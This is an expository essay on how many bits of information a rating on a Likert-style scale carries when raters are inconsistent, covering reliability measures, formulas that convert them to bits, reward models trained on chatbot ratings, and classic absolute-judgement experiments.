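# How much information a graded rating carries when raters are unreliable

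## What a rating reports and what can be lost

A rating scale, often called a Likert scale, is a fixed set of ordered answers, such as 1 to 5, from which a rater picks one for each item. Teachers use rating scales to mark essays, film websites use them to collect opinions, and AI companies use them to find out which of a chatbot's answers people think are good. The number of possible answers, or scale points, limits how much information one rating can carry. Ratings carry less than this maximum because raters contradict themselves and disagree with each other. Psychologists have been measuring the loss since the 1950s.

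Suppose an annotator (a person who judges chatbot answers, usually for pay) gives 4 out of 5 to a chatbot's reply to the question of what a linear graph is. What can someone learn from seeing that 4? Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of two replies to this question for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different chatbots' answers are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reprint both replies with their scores in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. The longer reply averaged 3.20 and the shorter one 3.92. Raters also differed more over the longer reply, whose scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.26 points, compared with 0.74 for the shorter one.

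So a 4 is an ordinary rating for either reply. Suppose someone sees a 4, knows it was given to one of the two replies, and would otherwise think each equally likely. If ratings follow a bell curve that raters round to whole points, about half of all raters would give the shorter reply a 4, and about a quarter would give one to the longer reply. The 4 therefore shifts the odds from even to about two to one for the shorter reply, so guessing the shorter reply would still be wrong about a third of the time. Neither paper reports these odds, which are calculated from the published averages and spreads.

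### Bits, and the most a scale could carry

The bit is information theory's unit for how much a bet like this improves. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, two bits settle a choice among four, and in general a choice among n takes log₂ n bits. A rating scale's nominal capacity, the most information one rating could carry, is therefore 1 bit for a two-point scale such as thumbs up or down, 2.32 bits for five points, 2.81 for seven and 3.32 for ten. Capacity grows slowly with the number of points, since each doubling adds exactly one bit.

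A scale reaches its nominal capacity only if raters use every point equally often. The general measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about which rating will come next:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of ratings at each point. Lopsided use lowers it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators score some 21,000 chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on several attributes, and for coherence the average came out at 3.64, because nearly all the answers were coherent. Whole-number scores with that average cannot have an entropy above about 1.1 bits, however they fall (again a calculation, not a figure from the paper). Half the nominal capacity has gone before anybody makes a mistake.

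However, a rater who picks among five points at random produces the full 2.32 bits of entropy and no information about the answers. A more useful measure is transmitted information, which textbooks call mutual information. It is the amount by which the rating reduces uncertainty about the underlying quality, the unobserved value that the rating is meant to measure. One way to compute it is to take the entropy of all the ratings and subtract the average entropy among ratings of items of equal quality. The subtracted entropy is variation that quality does not explain. *Artificial Hivemind* includes a similar quantity, the entropy of the 25 ratings that each answer received, which was often high.

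For the two replies about linear graphs, under the same bell-curve assumption, one rating transmits on average about 0.13 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the reply. Even modest error rates can lose much of the information. If a rater uses a two-point scale on equal numbers of good and bad answers and gets nine out of ten right, each rating transmits an average of 0.53 bits, so errors on a tenth of the items remove nearly half of the information the scale could carry.

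### Measures of agreement

Few studies of raters report information in bits. Most report how well ratings agree with other ratings, and formulas can convert some of these figures into bits under certain assumptions.

Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. For the two graph replies, the gap between the averages contributes a variance of about 0.13 and the scatter among raters about 1.07, so the reliability is roughly 0.11. Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters, so adding a few gibberish replies to the set would raise it sharply even if the raters were no better at judging graph theory.

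Test-retest reliability is the correlation between a rater's first and second ratings of the same items. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. If a rater scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a week later scores them 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the rater's test-retest reliability is 0.8.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters' ratings of the same items agree, and the choice of measure matters. If Ann scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and Ben, who is more lenient, scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores have a correlation of 1 even though they never give the same number. Some published figures also describe the average of a whole group rather than a single rater. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, object to a popular statistic, Cronbach's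 alpha, for this reason. Alpha grows with the number of raters, so 80 people whose scores correlate at only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. The average of all 80 may be usable, but one rating from the group carries very little information about what the group agrees on.

Weighted kappa is a chance-corrected measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is 1 for a gap of one point, 4 for a gap of two and 16 for a gap of four. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' average penalty to the average expected after shuffling one rater's scores at random. Suppose one rater scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The average penalty is 0.5, shuffling would make it 1.5, and weighted kappa is 0.67. Plain kappa, which treats every mismatch as equally bad, would be 0.33. Wang and colleagues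 chose the quadratic version for HelpSteer2 because a 0 against a 4 is a much worse disagreement than a 0 against a 1.

A rater can do well on the test-retest measure and badly on all the others. Kramer and colleagues had ten students per trait rate 200 photographs of faces from 1 to 7, and then, without warning, rate them all again. When students rated how dominant an unfamiliar face looked, their ratings correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but at only 0.37 with each other's. For how masculine or feminine the face looked, the two figures were 0.87 and 0.79. The study also included ratings of how much each face resembled the rater's own mother or father, on which raters ought to disagree. The correlation between raters was only 0.08 for unfamiliar faces, though none of them need have made a mistake.

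Judgements of chatbot text can show the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues asked eight annotators to rate how similar pairs of replies were, from 1 to 5, and repeated some pairs with the order reversed. Annotators gave the same score in 16 of 24 repeats, and no score changed by more than a point. But agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected statistic like kappa, for any number of raters), was 0.373. Twenty-four repeats are few, and they came in the same session as the originals, sometimes with as few as a dozen items in between, so annotators may have seemed more consistent because they remembered their earlier scores.

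### What the 4 is about

So far we have treated "underlying quality" as one thing. The gap between how well raters agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other suggests that it is at least three things, and the same rating of 4 carries a different number of bits about each.

The rating may reflect the rater's opinion at that moment, which can be sincere without lasting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people who scored the same chatbot exchange more than once on a hundred-point scale. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer looked balanced one time and evasive the other. Both reactions are reasonable. Another annotator scored a bare exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to believe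 that those scores reflect any opinion. These cases come from a set that the researchers selected for large inconsistencies, so they illustrate what can happen but do not measure how often.

The rating may instead be about her stable opinion, the part that would recur if she rated the item again. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) defines a preference as a consistent tendency to act as though one valued something, and treats a rating as a noisy report of it. Nobody can observe the preference directly, but if the same person rates an item twice, one rating cannot carry more information about the other than it carries about the preference. Repeated ratings therefore give a lower bound, in bits, on the information a rating carries about the preference, provided that the preference has not changed in between and the rater is not simply remembering her first answer.

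Finally, the rating may be about the quality on which raters agree, which is what the average of a great many raters would converge to. Raters can agree and still be wrong. They scored the shorter reply about linear graphs higher and disagreed about it less, but it defines a linear graph as one in which every point has exactly two connections. That definition describes a closed loop and contradicts the reply's own example.

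The face ratings show how much these targets can differ. If all raters spread their scores about equally widely, the two correlations for dominance divide the variance in one student's scores into 37% that she shares with other raters, 25% that reflects her own lasting taste, and 38% that did not persist to the second round. For masculinity, the same calculation gives 79%, 8% and 13%. (Kramer and colleagues do not report this split. Using a different method, they attribute 55% of the stable variance for dominance to private taste, compared with 40% in this calculation.) The part that did not persist includes both passing opinions and slips of attention, which repeated ratings cannot separate. Private taste seems to matter even more in how much people like a voice. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' ratings correlated with their own earlier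 ratings at 0.49 on average, and between 59% and 75% of the stable variance was private, depending on the style of singing or speech.

A rating carries at least as much information about what the rater thinks at that moment as about her stable opinion, and at least as much about her stable opinion as about the shared quality. This holds as long as the shared quality affects the rating only through her stable opinion, and her stable opinion affects it only through what she thinks at that moment, because each step can lose information and none can restore it. Which figure matters depends on the use. A film website recommending films to one viewer needs to know her stable opinion, especially her private taste. An AI company that wants one score for everybody needs to know the shared quality, so it treats private taste as noise.

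Disagreement between raters can come from error, which one would like to remove, or from real difference in taste, which one might want to keep. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to tell them apart. If raters repeat their own labels but differ from each other, the cause is probably perspective. If they also fail to repeat their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. To test this, 16 people labelled 200 texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, then labelled them again two weeks later, using categories such as "offensive" or "positive" rather than grades. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another person's 66.7% of the time. Two experts then judged which texts were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their judgments had no significant relation to the pattern of agreement. The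 experts hardly agreed with each other either, so the test may have failed because their judgments were a poor standard for comparison. The method remains plausible, but there is no evidence that it works.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a narrower rule that is easier to defend. It treats logical contradictions in the labels as errors and filters them out, but keeps cases where two annotators prefer the same answer and disagree over whether the other is "normal" or "bad". This removes only errors that create a contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues describe another kind, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each applies her reading consistently, so both would pass any retest. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, but it comes from an ambiguous question, and clearer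 instructions might remove it.

### How reward models use ratings

Much of the current interest in these losses comes from reward models, which developers train on human judgements of outputs so that the models can score new outputs. Those scores then steer the training of another model, typically a chatbot. The simplest kind of reward model predicts an answer's helpfulness rating, and training shrinks the squared difference between prediction and rating. The same method works with multi-attribute ratings, which give one item several scores, but the model has more outputs. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 model, for example, predicts helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other main method uses comparisons, in which annotators say which of two answers is better. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers usually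 rely on the Bradley–Terry model for these, which gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers the first answer at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recent reward model of this type, with one output score. Annotators can also grade the strength of their preference, from "slightly better" to "much better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) use this grade as a multiplier, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much in training as a "slightly better" one. They collected these comparisons for answers that had already been scored on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still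 preferred one answer, at least slightly, 45.5% of the time.

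## Calculating bits from reliability and the number of scale points

If we know how often a rater makes each kind of mistake, we can calculate transmitted information directly. Suppose chatbot answers fall into five equally common quality levels, and a rater scores them from 1 to 5. She gives the right score 60% of the time. Otherwise she is off by one point, too high or too low equally often, except that when she misjudges a 1 she always scores it 2, and when she misjudges a 5 she always scores it 4.

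Of every 100 ratings she gives, on average 16 are 1s, 24 are 2s, 20 are 3s, 24 are 4s and 16 are 5s. The entropy of this mix is 2.30 bits, almost the full nominal capacity of 2.32. But much of that is error. Her ratings of a level-3 answer split 20/60/20 across three points, which has an entropy of 1.37 bits, and the same goes for levels 2 and 4. For levels 1 and 5 the split is 60/40, or 0.97 bits. The average over the five levels is 1.21 bits. With R for the rating, Q for the underlying quality and H(R|Q) for that average, the transmitted information is

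I(R;Q) = H(R) − H(R|Q) ≈ 2.30 − 1.21 = 1.09 bits

So a rater who is never off by more than one point still loses over half of the information the scale could carry. Some of her ratings remove more uncertainty than others. A 5 removes 1.51 bits because it can only come from level 5 (with probability 3/4) or level 4, while a 4 removes only 0.86 bits because it can come from level 3, 4 or 5.

The same subtraction gives a formula for two-point ratings. If good and bad answers are equally common and a rater judges both kinds correctly with probability p, her ratings have an entropy of 1 bit. For an answer of known quality, the entropy of her rating is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so each rating transmits 1 − H(p) bits. This is 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy, as found earlier, 0.28 at 80%, 0.12 at 70% and 0.03 at 60%. Information falls much faster than accuracy. A rater who is right 60% of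 the time is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, but provides only 3% of the information a perfect rater would.

### From reliability to bits

Studies of real raters can seldom provide a table of errors, because nobody observes the underlying quality. They usually report a reliability, r, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in "true scores", the average scores that items would get over endless repeats. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares, 2024) shows that r is also the squared correlation between ratings and true scores. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) adds that r equals the unsquared correlation between two ratings of the same items if the ratings are "parallel", which roughly means that they have the same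 true scores and equally large, unrelated errors. If two parallel ratings correlate at 0.7, then r is 0.7, not 0.49, and each rating correlates with the true score at √0.7, or about 0.84.

To turn r into bits, suppose that a rating is the sum of the quality and an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves (normal, or Gaussian, distributions) with variances V_Q and V_E. A bell curve with variance V has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeV). The ratings have variance V_Q + V_E, and once the quality is fixed only V_E is left. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

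I = ½ log₂((V_Q + V_E) / V_E)

The error's share of the variance, V_E / (V_Q + V_E), is 1 − r, so

I = −½ log₂(1 − r)

*On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability* (2024), a follow-up by the same three authors, reaches this result starting from mutual information. It discusses mutual information as a reliability measure in its own right, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as 1 − e^(−2I), with I in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). For normally distributed variables, the rescaled figure is the squared correlation, and solving for I gives the formula above.

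| Reliability r | Bits per rating | Share of a five-point scale's 2.32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 72% |
| 0.96 | 2.32 | 100% |

A rating on an n-point scale carries the scale's full nominal capacity only if the error share is as low as 1/n², which is 4% for five points and 1% for ten. Few human judgements come close to that. The formula also assumes ratings on a continuous line, and rounding them to whole points loses some more information.

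To see how far off the formula is when its assumptions fail, we can apply it to the rater with five quality levels, whose ratings are known to carry 1.09 bits. Her ratings have a variance of 1.76, of which quality explains 1.42, so r is 0.81. The formula then gives 1.19 bits, which is about a tenth too high.

### Two ratings of the same item

The lower limit that Kluver and colleagues take from repeated ratings has a short proof. Write I(R₁;R₂) for the information that one rating carries about the other, which anyone can count from a table of pairs. Then consider how much the second rating and the quality together reveal about the first rating. One can add up the total in either order:

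I(R₁;Q) + I(R₁;R₂|Q) = I(R₁;R₂) + I(R₁;Q|R₂)

The second term on the left is what R₂ reveals about R₁ to someone who already knows the quality. If the errors are independent, this is zero. The last term on the right is what the quality still reveals about R₁ after R₂, and information cannot be negative. Therefore

I(R₁;R₂) ≤ I(R₁;Q)

This is a case of what information theorists call the data-processing inequality. The limit can fail if the errors are related.

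A rater who remembers her earlier score will repeat her earlier mistake, which raises I(R₁;R₂) and can push it above the information the rating carries about its target. When the target is shared quality, two raters who are both misled by a confident tone have the same effect. A change in a rater's preferences is less harmful if it is unrelated to the error in the first rating. It only makes the second rating a worse predictor of the first, so I(R₁;R₂) is still a valid lower bound for the first rating, but lower than necessary.

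For the five-level rater, two independent ratings of the same answer match 47% of the time and share 0.73 bits, compared with the true 1.09. In the bell-curve case the two ratings correlate at r, and the general formula for two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). So

I(R₁;R₂) = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

At r = 0.7 this is 0.49 bits, compared with 0.87 for the information about quality. The gap is proportionally wider for less reliable raters (0.21 and 0.50 at r = 0.5) and narrower for more reliable ones (1.20 and 1.66 at r = 0.9). The lower limit is useful when the bell curves are in doubt, because the inequality holds for ratings with any distribution. If the bell curves are assumed, the limit is unnecessary, since the larger figure can be calculated directly from r.

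Coarse scales lower it further. Suppose two bell-curve ratings with correlation r are each cut at the median, leaving only "above" or "below". How often do they agree? Picture the two ratings as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the angle θ between the lines has cosine r. The shadows have opposite signs for a share θ/π of the arrow's directions. The ratings therefore agree with probability

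p = 1 − θ/π = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

If two ratings correlate at r = 0.7 and each is cut at the median, the resulting two-point ratings agree 74.7% of the time. Both answers are equally common, so the two-point formula applies and gives 1 − H(0.747), or about 0.18 bits. The original ratings shared 0.49 bits, so the cut removes more than 60% of the shared information.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging n ratings leaves the quality's variance alone and divides the error variance by n, if the errors are independent. Since V_Q / V_E equals r/(1 − r), the average carries

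I = ½ log₂(1 + n·r/(1 − r))

At r = 0.5, one rating carries 0.5 bits, the average of three carries 1.0 and the average of ten carries 1.73. Once there are many raters, each extra bit requires four times as many. Ten ratings spread over ten answers would supply 5 bits in total, compared with 1.73 for ten ratings of one answer. Whether spreading them is better depends on whether the user needs to know a little about many answers or a lot about a few.

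These results depend heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose r is 0.5 but a fifth of the error variance is common to all raters, perhaps because they all favour long answers. Averaging cannot remove the common part, so ten raters supply 1.10 bits instead of 1.73, a hundred supply 1.27 instead of 3.33, and no number of raters can supply more than 1.29.

Asking one rater repeatedly has the same problem if the goal is to measure shared quality. In the face-rating study, the impression that students shared accounted for about 37% of the variance in one student's dominance ratings, and her own lasting taste accounted for about 25%. Under the bell-curve model, even an unlimited number of ratings from that student would carry only 0.66 bits about the shared impression, because averaging them would not remove the effect of her taste. One rating each from ten students would carry about 1.39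 bits.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The bell-curve formula does not give a minimum amount of information that holds for every distribution with a given correlation, though researchers have sometimes treated it as if it did. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) gives a counterexample, correcting a claim in an earlier paper that Grassberger co-wrote. If nearly all the data are at a single point and the rest are in a small cluster some distance away, the correlation can be as close to 1 as one likes while the information is close to zero.

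Something similar could easily happen with ratings. Two raters might score 100 answers and both give 5 to the 99 that are fine and 1 to the one that is gibberish. Their ratings would correlate perfectly, so the formula would give infinite information. Each rating would actually carry 0.08 bits, because almost all of them are 5s and therefore easy to predict.

The formula gives a true minimum if both variables follow bell curves, as Foster and Grassberger confirm. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (Bowsher and Voliotis, 2014) shows that a rating carries at least −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits about quality, where ρ is the correlation between the two, even if only quality follows a bell curve. The paper proves this for continuous outputs, but the argument also works for a five-point scale. Predicting quality from the rating with a straight line leaves errors whose variance is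 1 − ρ² times that of quality, and a bell curve has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance. In the five-level example, quality was spread evenly, so this guarantee did not apply, and the formula overestimated the number of bits.

The estimate from reliability can also be too low. For the two replies about linear graphs, a reliability of 0.11 gives 0.08 bits, while the direct calculation gave 0.13. Raters disagreed much more about the longer reply, so a very low score is strong evidence that the rated reply was the longer one. The estimate misses this evidence because a correlation reflects differences in average score, not in spread.

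Westrin (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability is Robust to Analytic Choice*, looked for this extra information in 50 measures from psychological tests that people had taken twice, such as reaction times when naming the ink colour of a word. The study estimated mutual information without assuming bell curves and compared it with −½ log(1 − r²). None of the 50 measures reliably exceeded the formula, and neither did any of the 1,200 results from 24 variations of the analysis. However, with about 54 people per measure, the smallest excess the study could typically detect was 0.279 nats, or 0.40 bits. The typical measure had a reliability of about 0.6, for which the formula gives only 0.34 bits in total, so the true information could have been double the formula's value without the study detecting it. The measures were also mostly timings and error rates, which behave differently from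 ratings on a few fixed points.

#### Uneven spacing

A correlation treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but Vanbelle and colleagues point out that the numbers on an ordered scale are only labels and that any distance between them is arbitrary. Mutual information avoids this problem because, as Liu and colleagues explain, any reversible relabelling leaves it unchanged, while only linear changes preserve a correlation.

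The difference can be large. If someone records the five-level rater's 5s as 10s, her ratings still carry 1.09 bits, because anyone can change the 10s back to 5s. But her reliability drops from 0.81 to 0.61, which lowers the formula's result from 1.19 bits to 0.69.

One remedy is to use ranks. Foster and Grassberger calculate the least information compatible with a given rank correlation, which is only slightly below the bell-curve value (0.49 bits compared with 0.52 at a rank correlation of 0.72). They assume there are no ties and break any that occur by adding small random amounts. Five-point ratings have many ties, so breaking them this way would weaken the correlation.

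Another option is the polychoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two bell-curve variables correlated before they were cut into categories. Gadermann, Guhn and Zumbo explain how to build reliability figures from it in *Estimating ordinal reliability for Likert-type and ordinal item response data*. It is the wrong choice for calculating bits because it describes the ratings before the loss from rounding. After a median split, two ratings with an original correlation of 0.7 share 0.18 bits. Their ordinary correlation is then 0.49, from which the formula gives 0.20 bits, a good approximation. Their polychoric correlation is still 0.7, from which the formula gives 0.49 bits.

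#### Lopsided and similar items

The two-point formula, 1 − H(p), requires good and bad answers to be equally common. If nine answers in ten are good, a judge who is right 90% of the time about both kinds transmits 0.21 bits per judgement, down from 0.53 when the two kinds are equally common. Even a perfect judge would transmit only 0.47 bits, because the answers are more predictable. *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) proves a lower limit of 1 − H((1 + c)/2) for any two-valued variables, however unequal their frequencies, where c is the size of their covariance when coded as +1 and −1. The limit is exact when both answers are equally common. In the nine-in-ten example it is only 0.06 bits, too far below the actual 0.21 to be of much use.

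Reliability depends partly on the items being rated, so a figure in bits calculated from it applies to a set of items as well as to a rater and a scale. Suppose a rater's errors have a variance of 0.5. On a mixed set of answers whose quality has a variance of 2, r is 0.8 and each rating carries 1.16 bits. On a more uniform set with a variance of 0.5, r is 0.5 and each rating carries 0.50 bits, though the rater is just as careful. The lower figure is correct, because a rating carries less information when the items are alike. A company that measured its annotators on the output of a weak chatbot therefore could not assume the same figure for a strong one whose answers are all fairly good.

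#### Weighted kappa in place of reliability

Many annotated datasets come with a weighted kappa but no reliability figure. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that quadratically weighted kappa can be used as the reliability, because with more than about 20 items it is equivalent to an intraclass correlation (the share of variance that comes from the items). Unweighted and linearly weighted kappa can't be interpreted this way.

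Even the quadratic version differs from an ordinary correlation in one important way. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, write it as

κ = 2C / (V₁ + V₂ + (n/(n − 1))·(m₁ − m₂)²)

where C is the covariance of the two raters' scores, V₁ and V₂ are their variances, m₁ and m₂ are their averages and n is the number of items. A gap between the averages lowers kappa but has no effect on the correlation. Ann and the more lenient Ben, whose scores correlated perfectly, have a kappa of only 0.57. Anybody who knows which of them gave a score can correct for Ben's leniency and lose nothing, so kappa makes the ratings look less informative than they are. If nobody recorded who rated what, the leniency does become noise, and kappa is the fairer figure.

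De Raadt and colleagues also include real data from two observers who each judged the same teacher on 35 aspects of classroom practice, using a four-point scale from "predominantly weak" to "predominantly strong". The observers agreed on 27 of the 35. The table below converts each coefficient to bits with −½ log₂(1 − x²), the formula for two ratings of the same item. The last row is a direct count from the observers' paired scores. The bit values are calculated from the published figures.

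| Measure of agreement | Published value | Bits shared by the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Direct count | – | 0.86 |

The ordinary correlation gives the closest estimate, and linear kappa gives one that is too low by nearly half. The second observer was stricter, giving a 3 to seven items that the first had given a 4, which lowers the kappas. The close match in the last two rows is partly luck, because direct counts from as few as 35 items tend to be too high. De Raadt and colleagues found that the coefficients differ more as agreement rises. These differences have a large effect on the calculated bits because the formula is steepest at high agreement, where raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 adds half a bit.

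### Why equal bits need not be equally useful

Bowsher and Voliotis note that mutual information equals the expected gain for a forecaster who states probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Bits are exactly the right measure for such a forecaster. Most people who use ratings have other aims, and a rating with fewer bits can serve them better.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that is easy to restate in terms of ratings. An editor receives drafts that are hopeless (3/8 of them), fixable (3/8) or ready (1/4), and must either revise or publish each one. Revising a fixable draft earns 1 point, publishing a ready one earns 1 point, and everything else earns nothing. She can consult one of two assistants, who both give thumbs up or down:

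- The first gives a thumbs down to two-thirds of the hopeless drafts, two-thirds of the fixable ones and none of the ready ones.
- The second gives a thumbs down to all of the hopeless drafts, a third of the fixable ones and none of the ready ones.

The second assistant's verdict carries 0.66 bits about the draft, more than twice the first's 0.31. Yet the editor earns an average of 1/2 a point per draft with the first and only 3/8 with the second. Much of the second assistant's information is about which drafts are hopeless, and nothing she does with those earns anything. (The bits are calculated from the published probabilities. Rauh and colleagues print one of the entropies involved as 0.415 when it should be 0.811, which does not affect their result.)

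According to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which Rauh and colleagues build on, one rating is better than another for every purpose only when scrambling or merging its values could produce the other. Five-point ratings are never worse than the same ratings merged into thumbs up and down, since a user who prefers the merged version can do the merging. The theorem doesn't guarantee this when raters use a two-point scale from the start, because they may make different mistakes on it. The better scale can then depend on the use.

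Two scales can carry the same number of bits but lead to different errors because of how people interpret the ratings. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) gives an example in which half the items have a true score of 30 out of 100 and the other half 60, so the true average is 45. On a two-point scale that divides the range evenly, the two groups get 0 and 1. Converting these ratings back to the 100-point range gives an average of 50, an error of 5. On a three-point scale from 0 to 2, the groups also get 0 and 1, but a 1 now converts to 50, so the average is 25, an error of 20. Both scales separate the groups perfectly and carry exactly 1 bit. A user who knew that 0 meant 30 and 1 meant 60 would get the right average from either scale.

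For a company that wants to know which of two answers is better, the natural measure is how often ratings put a pair in the right order. Under the bell-curve model, the difference between two answers' ratings correlates at √r with the difference in their quality. By the same geometry as for the median split, one rating of each answer gives the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(√r)/π, ignoring ties. As r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this probability rises from 75% to 90%, so errors fall by more than half, while the information per rating more than triples, from 0.50 to 1.66 bits.

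## Laboratory experiments on how many levels people can tell apart

In the 1950s psychologists found a way to count people's errors of judgement directly, by asking them to judge physical quantities such as the pitch of a tone or the saltiness of water. They called the task absolute judgement, though later papers often use the name absolute identification. The experimenter picks a set of stimuli that differ in one respect, say eight tones from low to high, and numbers them. The listener hears one tone at a time, in random order, and answers with its number. After many trials, a table of confusions shows how often the listener gave each answer to each tone. This table has the same form as the one for the imaginary rater with five quality levels, and the same subtraction gives the information in bits.

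Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, gathered the early results. In one set of experiments, the psychologist Irwin Pollack asked listeners to identify tones by pitch and told them the right answer after each attempt. He used between 2 and 14 tones, ranging from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second. Listeners never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. As Pollack added tones, the transmitted information rose to about 2 bits and then levelled off near 2.5, although perfect identification of 14 tones would have given 3.8. Miller calls this limit the listener's channel capacity. A capacity of 2.5 bits is equivalent to identifying about six tones without error.

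Other senses gave similar figures. The last column below is 2 to the power of the number of bits, rounded.

| What people judged | Bits per judgement | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line (chord of fixed length) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | 5 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 |

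The mean across all the attributes in Miller's review was 2.6 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. Miller equates this mean with about 6.5 categories, though 2^2.6 is closer to 6.

People's senses are much sharper than these figures suggest. Listeners can often tell two neighbouring tones from the set apart perfectly when they hear only those two, but confuse them when they come one at a time among many others. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment with three sets of tones, the narrowest running from 420 to 563 Hz and the widest from 363 to 652 Hz. Listeners made almost the same pattern of errors with all three. Miller gives the example of a listener who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another, but cannot identify all ten when they are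 mixed together.

People do best at the two ends of the range, partly because they can err in only one direction there. This is also part of the reason the imaginary rater's 5s were more informative than her 4s. According to Stewart and colleagues, correcting for this greatly reduces the advantage of the end stimuli.

The limit varies from person to person. Miller mentions people with absolute pitch who can identify 50 or 60 tones, which is nearly 6 bits, and says he cannot explain it. Nizami's *Memory model of information transmitted in absolute judgment* (2011) reviews many studies in which practice, motivation and being told the right answers also raised the limit.

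### Does offering more answers help?

Hake and Garner's pointer experiment comes closest to a question about rating scales. They showed people a pointer at one of 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions between two marks. In one version people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they could choose only among the positions in use. Both versions transmitted nearly the same amount of information, and Miller concludes that the number of available answers had nothing to do with the limit of 3.25 bits.

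This is good evidence that offering more answers than positions does little harm, at least when people judge pointers, though Nizami cites later experiments in which people generally did best when the number of answers matched the number of stimuli. The experiment did not test whether a short scale is enough, because neither version ever offered fewer answers than positions. A five-point scale would have capped the information at 2.32 bits, nearly one bit less than people could convey.

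### Whether the limit is an artefact

Nizami argues that the plateau in these curves is an illusion, and that transmitted information really rises to a peak and then falls as the experimenter adds stimuli. The argument relies on a statistical bias that the psychologist A. W. MacRae publicised in 1970. A table of confusions from a limited number of trials contains chance patterns, and the formula counts those patterns as information. The usual approximation for the excess, in bits, is

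excess ≈ (s − 1)(a − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where s is the number of stimuli, a the number of possible answers and N the number of trials. With five stimuli, five answers and 1,000 trials it is about 0.01 bits, which hardly matters. With 20 stimuli and 20 answers it is 0.26 bits, and with only 500 trials it would be twice that. So the bias is worst where the true curve might be falling, and it could make a fall look like a plateau.

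Garner's loudness data show how much the method of calculation matters. According to Nizami, when Garner pooled all the listeners' judgements in one table, the transmitted information fell from 2.32 bits with five tones to 1.62 bits with 20. The first figure looks suspicious because it is the maximum possible with five tones and would mean that nobody made a mistake. When Garner instead calculated the information for each listener separately, the average levelled off as the number of tones increased.

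Nizami recommends pooling listeners' data because a table with more trials has less bias. But if one listener consistently calls a tone 12 and another consistently calls it 14, their difference appears as confusion in the pooled table, even though each may be perfectly informative. The same thing happened with Ann and Ben when nobody recorded who had given which score. Pooled figures therefore understate what one listener transmits, while separate figures from few trials overstate it. The true figure for 20 tones is probably between the two. Whether the curve has a plateau or a gentle peak, people do not transmit much more than a few bits on attributes like loudness.

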